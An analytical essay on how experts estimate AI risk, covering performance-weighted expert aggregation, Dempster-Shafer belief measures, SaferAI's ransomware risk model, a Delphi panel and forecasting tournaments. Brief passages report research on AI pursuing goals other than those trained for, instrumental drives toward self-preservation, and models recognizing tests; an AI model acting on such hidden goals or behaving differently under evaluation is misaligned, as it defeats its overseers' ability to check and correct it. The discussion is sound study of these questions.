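Weights chosen to fit a set of test questions will look good on those questions, so a fair comparison must be out of sample, on questions not used to set the weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs out of sample and whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question.

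Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions and used those weights to predict the missing answer. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of Clemen's 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 of 14 about 21 percent of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

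Cooke objected that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is unfair to them. Colson and Cooke (2017) illustrate the problem with a coin in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. One expert says the chance of heads is 80 percent and another says 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined chance of tails is 50 percent. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert's weight rises to four times the second's, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32 percent. The test then scores this combination on the removed tail, so each removal shifts weight toward the experts who did worse on the question being scored.

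The objection is sound, so Clemen's result probably understates how well the method works. Cooke instead split the test questions in half, set the weights using one half and scored them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of 26 such comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, 20 or more wins would happen by chance about once in 200 times. (Cooke gives odds of about 1 in 800, but that is the chance of 21 or more wins.) The comparisons were not fully independent, because each study supplied two of them.

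Colson and Cooke ran a larger test on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They used 80 percent of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 times. The combined score for performance weights, calibration times information, was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights. The ratio was about 3.4 on the questions used to set the weights, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from scoring the method on the same questions that set its weights.

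Performance weights did better out of sample because their distributions were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, though somewhat less well calibrated. Someone who wants a sharper estimate may accept that trade, but a regulator who mainly fears an unpleasant surprise could reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights. Equal weights were better in a few studies, and Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might use them when a study's own out-of-sample test favors them.

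The evidence is also less independent because the method's inventor helped produce most of the favorable results. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, found no significant difference in a test of 40 older studies, but they tested by removing one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke found discrepancies in Lin and Cheng's figures. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers still disagree about performance weights. There is less reason to use more elaborate methods, since Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, found no evidence that neural networks, fuzzy algorithms or other complicated processing of expert judgments improves on simple combination.

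### From the test questions to the real one

All of these comparisons use performance on some test questions to predict performance on others. Colson and Cooke point out that researchers can rarely check experts' answers to the real questions, because nobody learns the true answers in time. The comparisons therefore hardly test the assumption that skill on test questions carries over to the real ones.

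Rae and Alexander describe a long dispute about weighting experts by their performance on test questions. The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that these questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty as numbers, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could outweigh an overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why calibration on the test questions would not carry over to the questions being studied.

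A hypothetical example from Cooke shows how this emphasis on calibration can favor the less useful forecaster. Two forecasters give the probability of rain on 1,000 days. When the first says 15 percent, it rains on 15 percent of those days, and likewise for every other figure. The second uses the same figures equally often, but it never rains when this forecaster gives less than 50 percent and always rains when the figure is higher. Cooke calls the second forecaster wildly inaccurate and objects to scoring rules of the Brier type because they rate this forecaster more highly. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do much better with the second forecaster. Calibration matters more when a decision depends on the exact size of a probability, such as setting a safety limit.

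Cooke's assumption is more reasonable when the test questions resemble the question the experts are being asked to judge. In 1988 Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on questions from the experts' own field, so the test questions have to come from that field. Even then the match may be poor. Before Columbia's last flight, test questions about foam strikes would have had to come from experiments with small pieces. Engineers who knew those experiments well would have scored better, whether or not they understood what a piece 400 times larger would do.

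### Very large errors in point forecasts

The starfish panel's misplaced answer fits a wider pattern. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined a large collection of expert forecasts from several fields. The errors of point forecasts, or single best guesses, appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. When Cooke averaged simulated samples from such distributions, the averages might never settle, because new extreme values kept shifting them.

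A larger panel can be worse when a few experts make very large errors, even though the formula for independent errors implies that it should be better. Suppose the true value is 1, and 99 percent of experts answer about 1, but 1 percent answer 1,000 because they misread the units or used a bad model. A panel of five has a 95 percent chance of containing no such answer, in which case its average will be about right. A panel of 100 has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, which would make its average about 11 or higher.

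Using the median answer instead of the mean protects against a single extreme value. Cooke recommends that experts give probability distributions, which the analyst then averages, and that point forecasts not be combined at all. If one expert in a hundred believes the value is near 1,000, averaging places only 1 percent of the combined probability there. With distributions, having more experts and more varied experts both improved the panels' calibration. Weighting experts by performance does better than weighting them equally.

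The combined judgment also depends on how the analyst averages the distributions. Suppose one expert is sure that a value lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100. Averaging the ends of their ranges, as the IDEA protocol does, gives 45 to 55, where neither expert thinks the truth can be. Averaging the probabilities gives each of the original ranges a 50 percent chance, which preserves the disagreement. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, averaging the ends produced distributions too poorly calibrated to pass a standard statistical test. Hemming and colleagues know of this evidence but still recommend their method for now, because it is quick and participants understand it.

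### Belief and plausibility

Even a carefully estimated probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts also report belief and plausibility, two measures from a mathematical theory of evidence called Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

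Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces. The plausibility is 4/6, because you know of only two blank faces. The probability depends on what you assume about the unseen faces. It is 1/3 if you assume they resemble the seen ones, and 5/12 if you give each an even chance of having a star. The belief and the plausibility are the same under both assumptions.

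Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for the outcome, the evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, with no ignorance, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, with almost no knowledge. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

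Combining these judgments is harder. Suppose one expert has evidence of strength 0.15 for a catastrophe and another has 0.20, neither has evidence against it, and their evidence is independent. The combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, higher than either expert's own. If both experts had read the same articles, this calculation would count the same evidence twice, so Lohn recommends a different rule that gives a result between the two experts' values. If the experts instead treat the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 as evidence against catastrophe, two standard rules, Dempster's and Yager's, give beliefs of 0.042 and 0.03 respectively. Yager's rule also assigns the conflict between the experts to ignorance, which raises the plausibility of catastrophe to 0.32.

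Lohn admits that the choice of rule is an important weakness and some rules can give paradoxical results. The best-known example is from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 percent sure of concussion, and each allows a 1 percent chance of a brain tumor. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumor certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out.

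Lohn also concedes that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify something unknowable, and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. One can count the faces of the die, but an expert assessing a new technology has to judge how much of the relevant evidence is missing, which may be as hard as judging the risk.

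Policymakers can get much of the benefit without choosing any rule. Lohn suggests that they keep asking for the probability of an event, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is that it will happen and that it won't. The answers show whether a low probability comes from good evidence of safety or from little evidence of any kind.

They can also show when more research would be worth its cost. Suppose you lose $60 if the die shows a star, and someone offers to insure you for $25. At a probability of 1/3 the expected loss is $20, so the insurance looks slightly too expensive, but depending on the unseen faces, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10 to $40. Insurance at $50 would be too expensive whatever those faces show, but at $25 the right choice depends on them, so it would be worth paying something to see another face before deciding.

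## What experts on advanced AI know and what they extrapolate

An expert who gives a single probability for an AI catastrophe has combined estimates of several different things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. To estimate the risk that criminals will use AI to break into companies, for example, someone has to answer questions that no single profession covers. They have to judge what the AI can do, whether it will refuse to help, and whether it works as well on a real company's network as it did in a test. They also have to judge how many criminals will try, how well companies will defend themselves, and how police, insurers and governments will respond.

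### Five parts and who knows them

| Part of the risk | What experts have | Who knows it best |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capabilities | Scores on fixed sets of tasks | AI developers and independent testers |
| Behavior in tests | Experiments in invented situations | AI safety researchers |
| Behavior in new settings | Some incidents, and extrapolation from tests | Nobody yet |
| Attackers and defenders | Incident reports and threat intelligence | Security specialists |
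| Response of institutions | The history of other technologies | Economists, lawyers, political scientists |

The first two parts come closest to hard facts. Testers can give every new model the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and others can repeat the measurement. Researchers can also put a model into an invented situation many times and count how often it lies or breaks a rule.

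Behavior in new settings is much harder to judge. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that developers create an AI model by fitting billions or trillions of internal values to data, not by assembling parts they designed, so they have no blueprint for predicting what it will do. Observing the model in the laboratory is unlikely to make anyone certain of how it will behave elsewhere, or of what happens when several AI systems interact.

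A machine-learning engineer may know the first part very well and be a layperson on the last two. Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that many AI experts also know little of the research on how AI might behave in new settings. Of the 111 experts surveyed, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. The survey can't show whether learning these ideas makes people worry or whether worried people read about them, and knowing an argument doesn't make it correct. But experts who dismiss the risk without knowing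 the main argument for it haven't evaluated that argument.

### A model of ransomware

The research organization SaferAI made one of the first attempts to combine such evidence into a number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine models of different cyberattacks. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them, which concerns ransomware.

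The attackers in this scenario are groups of about ten criminals with roughly $1 million in resources. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steal data, encrypt what remains and demand payment. Before considering AI, Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage without it as

10 groups × 200 attempts per group × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million

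An attack has to succeed at all nine steps, as with an AND gate in a fault tree, so the success rate is the product of the chances of success at each step. Those chances range from 50 percent for running malicious code to 90 percent for collecting the data.

The estimated number of groups rests mostly on judgment. The team assumed that 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers, are active worldwide, and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40 percent of the groups attack companies of this size, and that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data. Of the remaining 32, 29 percent would get in through a software flaw, which leaves about 10. The 40 percent figure for stealing and encrypting data was the most usable of several published figures. Other sources found data theft in 83 to 96 percent of ransomware cases. Those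 figures don't measure quite the same thing, but using 90 percent would more than double the estimated damage.

The team used three rough methods to estimate the number of attempts per year, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The 350 estimate relies on records of successful attacks per affiliate, which the team read as attacks per person. Some of the records do describe individual criminals, but the affiliates of LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, may have been groups, as many affiliates are elsewhere in the model. If so, their records would imply about 35 attempts per group.

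The team checked the result by scaling the model up to all affiliates. This implied about $600 million a year in ransom payments, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The baseline is therefore less likely to be wildly wrong, although errors in separate factors could cancel out. The check also covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in the model, and not the cost of recovery, which makes up the rest.

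### From benchmark scores to damage

To add AI, the team used two benchmarks as measurable stand-ins for its abilities. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programs that pay people for finding them. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine a series of AI systems, each able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty. For each system, the experts estimated quantities such as how many groups would attack and how often they would succeed.

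Real systems don't solve the tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from an OpenAI system that had detected five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. The team added these ranks to get 113, then treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. This is a convention for entering a score into the model. The system had actually solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

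Some of the links between benchmarks and attacks are also weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the team used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays. They chose it because it includes cryptography, and they thought strong encryption might affect the negotiations. They acknowledge that this choice isn't ideal.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, and the design called for about 50 estimates from each expert. They thought AI would increase the damage, and that an AI able to solve every task would increase it much more. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so the second case is probably the better guide today.

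For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists. They compared the simulated experts with the human experts on ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply together, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times larger.

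Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones could narrow the answer down much. The simulated experts were more certain than the humans, yet their 90 percent range for yearly ransomware damage with the best AI of 2025 ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They hope that publishing the numbers will let other experts say precisely where they disagree, and the detailed appendices make that possible.

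### Where the nine experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed mostly about which obstacles matter. Some expected AI to bring in new attackers by supplying skills they lack. Others replied that skill was never the main barrier, since LockBit had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit and criminals need a reputation before victims take their threats seriously. AI could save attackers a lot of time finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, but it was unclear whether a gang would want to attack more often if that drew police attention.

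They were especially uncertain about whether an AI that excels at hacking would also negotiate well. In earlier models, abilities tended to rise together, so a model that programmed well usually wrote well too. Newer training methods concentrate on technical problems and may have weakened that connection. An expert who learned this pattern from older models could therefore be wrong about newer ones.

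Experts' estimates of quantities varied more than their estimates of probabilities, and the quantity estimates spread further apart for more capable AI. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts were also answering questions about AI systems that nobody had yet seen.

The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they measured the correlation between an answer's distance from the group's average and the width of its range. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts, with an average of 0.38, so some were hardly less certain when their answers were far from everyone else's. This is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because an outlier may have good reasons, and Murray and colleagues note that the whole group could be far from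 the truth.

Two answers looked incoherent. One expert gave a value for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and had apparently ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, which may be reasonable, for example if the expert thinks puzzle-solving has nothing to do with the factor in question.

The simulated experts also made mistakes. They sometimes predicted less added risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. In two of the nine scenarios, they implied that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage. They suggested that AI tools might hinder attackers, but part of this reduction came from how they expressed uncertainty. Where the baseline had a long tail of very bad outcomes, they often gave a narrower and more even range, which lowers the average.

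Small errors also compound in this kind of model. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of the nine steps by 10 percent, their estimate of the chance of a successful attack will be 15 percent instead of the correct 6.4 percent.

### Obstacles to better models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles to reliable AI risk models. Several people who wrote it, including Malcolm Murray, had worked on the cyber study, so the problems it lists are partly ones they had run into themselves.

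Nobody can list in advance all the ways AI might fail. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace, by contrast, can clearly specify and bound the possible failures. The history of reactor studies suggests that the difference is only of degree, since the Reactor Safety Study team analyzed only two plant designs and still underestimated fires. But a general-purpose AI can do a far wider range of things than a reactor, in settings its developers never considered. The SaferAI models cannot cover a truly new kind of attack, because they start from attacks that have already happened.

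The three kinds of evidence available for AI (benchmarks, incident reports and expert judgment) all have problems too. Benchmarks indicate whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, and developers may tune them to score well. Incident reports seldom record whether AI played any part. As more criminals adopt AI, researchers will find it harder to observe attacks made without it, so the baseline for comparison will become less certain. The workshop report points out that experts struggle to fill these gaps with judgment when they lack data from benchmarks and incidents.

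Another problem is that the factors in a model can depend on one another. A model with 5 factors has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 factors has 45. Most current AI risk models treat the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A single improvement in AI could easily make attackers more numerous, faster and more successful at once.

Few people know both AI and the field in which it might do harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper to the cyber study, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give this shortage as their reason for trying AI models as estimators. That may help with the workload, but an AI model has learned largely from what human experts have published, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

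The cyber models also leave out much of what defenders and institutions might do. They assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders will adopt AI more slowly than attackers. The team had some evidence for both assumptions, but if either is too pessimistic, the models overstate the added damage.

### A panel of 272 experts

A much larger group has judged AI risks without modeling each one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons, was to cause various levels of harm within five years.

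The panel put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments carried on as usual. It gave 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition between developers or states. With what the study called pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because "catastrophe" could mean very different things: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. American regulators typically value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh a rule's costs and benefits. By that standard, a million deaths is at least a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts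 may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

The risks also overlap. An AI that helps to make a biological weapon could fall under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different names, that chance could be little higher than the chance from the largest risk alone. The published averages don't show which case is closer to what the panel believed.

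Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 percent threshold. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, indicates how precisely they measured the panel's average opinion. The interval would shrink if they asked more people, even if those people knew nothing new.

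Agreement between this panel and the other studies is weaker support than it seems. Murray, who led the cyber study, also co-wrote the workshop report and the Delphi study, as did Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman. Most small research fields have such overlaps, but they make shared errors more likely.

The panel's ranking is probably more useful than its percentages. Experts worry more about weapons and dangerous capabilities than about most other items, which can help a government decide which risks to study first. But the ranking covers subjects as different as unemployment and bioweapons, and few people know enough about both to compare them.

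### Reactors, software, dynamos and evolution

Where experts on AI lack direct evidence, they reason from other cases, and much of their disagreement comes from using different cases. Bartha's two conditions are a good way to examine these analogies. The source case must show a clear connection, and the target case must not differ from it in any critical way.

Nuclear regulators require developers to trace how accidents could happen, set limits on acceptable risk, and have outsiders check the work. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with firm requirements that rule out certain events. They want the same for AI, but admit that firm guarantees are hard to give for a system whose workings nobody fully understands. Reactors, by contrast, obey well-known physics and don't change their behavior during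 inspections. Nuclear power is therefore an example of a mature safety system, but it provides very little evidence about the probability of an AI disaster.

Earlier software seems a closer match, since AI models are software and run on the same machines. Decades of experience show that large programs contain flaws their makers missed, that attackers find some of them, and that testing covers only a fraction of possible inputs. All of this very likely applies to AI. But programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code and fix them. Touzet and colleagues quote a comparison in which scientists' understanding of AI models is more like their understanding of "growing brains or biological cells" than of aeroplanes or power plants. An expert who expects to patch a dangerous tendency in an AI model like an ordinary bug is therefore assuming that its cause can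 be traced as easily as a fault in ordinary code.

People who expect AI to change society gradually often cite electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s but saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor, and took decades to redesign their buildings around a small motor for each machine. The delay came from reorganizing work, which companies that adopt AI also have to do.

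In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative, but think people and organizations will determine how fast those effects arrive. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, which is extremely good, and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, benchmark scores are a poor guide to AI's effects, because benchmarks consist mainly of tasks with checkable answers. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this must lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

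The electricity comparison is weakest on that last possibility. Dynamos didn't help engineers design better dynamos, and criminals couldn't copy them over the internet. Slow adoption by most companies also does little to limit a risk that a few reckless users could create. The history of electricity is reasonable evidence about AI's effects on productivity and jobs, but much weaker evidence about weapons or loss of control.

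Experts who worry about AI pursuing the wrong goals often compare AI training to biological evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors have surviving children, but it produced creatures who enjoy sex and use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison to argue that training an AI to achieve one goal may produce a system that pursues another. The two goals lead to the same behavior in the training environment and to different behavior only when conditions change.

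The connection in the source case is clear, so this analogy meets Bartha's first condition better than a mere likeness would, but whether it meets the second is disputed. AI developers can, to some extent, examine their systems' motives, choose what the systems learn and retrain the ones that go wrong, none of which was possible in evolution. Evolution shows that selection for one result can produce a mind that wants another, but we can't infer from it how often this happens when the people doing the selecting are looking for the problem.

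### The dispute over extinction probabilities

None of these source cases gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction, yet experts regularly state one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such figures, though they don't object to forecasting in general or to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They reason that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways.

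Car insurers can estimate risk from similar past cases, but forecasters have no good set of such cases, or reference class, for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

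A forecaster could instead use a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to the damage it does. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier and point out that they don't address loss of control.

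That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which we might trust because of a good record on other questions. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction this century was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past accuracy can settle who is right. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first gets the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

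That goes too far. The number is so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough. Researchers could also check a forecaster more directly by finding 300 unrelated events to which the forecaster gives a 1 percent chance each. If none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because a calibrated one would see that result only about 5 percent of the time. The other objection is harder to answer. Skill at judging ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction, and no record can show that it does.

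Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be drawn to forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who give zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages higher estimates when in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

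Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader, commenting on the essay, asks how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader adds that policies should also help if the risk is high.

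The reader is right that discrediting an estimate of 10 percent doesn't provide evidence for 0.01 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor promise to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay, but by the standards of this one, the claim would need support from past cases, a theory or a track record. Their view on the burden of proof is easier to defend, because it concerns what governments owe their citizens and doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks governments also owe citizens protection from uncertain dangers could reasonably put the burden elsewhere.

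Another reader points out that a single extinction probability doesn't specify what people do in the meantime. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no comparable baseline, because companies work on making their products controllable anyway. A policymaker needs to know how the risk would differ between two policies, and two experts who both say 5 percent may disagree completely about that difference. The Delphi study's two scenarios partly address this, although "pragmatic mitigations" is still vague.

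### Which claims are firmer

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied predictions about AI, considers expert opinion nearly worthless for estimating when advanced AI will arrive. But he thinks claims about how such systems would behave are much firmer, because they depend more on arguments than on expertise. His example is Steve Omohundro's paper on "AI drives," an early version of the argument for instrumental convergence. He draws an analogy with the iPhone. Forecasters failed to predict when such a device would appear, but once it did, the usual economics of copying and competition applied to it.

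Separating the questions this way is sensible, and an outsider can check an argument's logic more easily than an expert's intuition. But Armstrong also says that we can be fairly confident of a high risk if advanced AI is built, and the iPhone comparison doesn't support that. Economists had seen copying and competition in many products before the iPhone, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligent AI. Omohundro's argument also assumes a system that consistently pursues goals. Such a system plausibly has reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Whether the systems companies train will consistently pursue goals outside the laboratory is an empirical question, and so far experts have to answer it mostly by extrapolating from tests.

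## How accurate expert forecasts about AI have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. But many people who make such forecasts have also predicted test scores, company revenues and the results of experiments, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that produced the extinction estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, along with 89 superforecasters. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants forecast individually, worked in teams and revised their answers. Participants could win prizes by writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

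The organizers could not pay people for being right about 2100, so for years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. They asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. People who do well at this also tend to forecast short-range events well, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. In both groups, participants who did better at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they predicted one another better, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

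The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of that disagreement. When a subset of participants assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high.

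Experts and superforecasters barely changed their minds after four months of arguing about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants give simpler explanations, such as hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and waits of a week or more for replies. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

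The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement pays unusual attention to extinction risks. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. Wording probably affects people less if they are used to working with probabilities, but even a much smaller effect would matter for an estimate below 1 percent.

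### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Four of the questions concerned AI. Three were about benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

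| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong about all four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Because they were linked, they are good evidence that both groups made one large mistake, and that the superforecasters' was larger.

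Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air per year and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

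Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but predicting no change would have been badly wrong about the AI benchmarks.

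The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-run risk. But the tournament's report found that the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people predict the same events for 2025 and disagree only about 2100, the results for 2025 can't show which of them is right. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show that the optimists and pessimists are equally right about long-run risk.

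### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute asks them forecasting questions about AI roughly once a month, and superforecasters and members of the public also answer.

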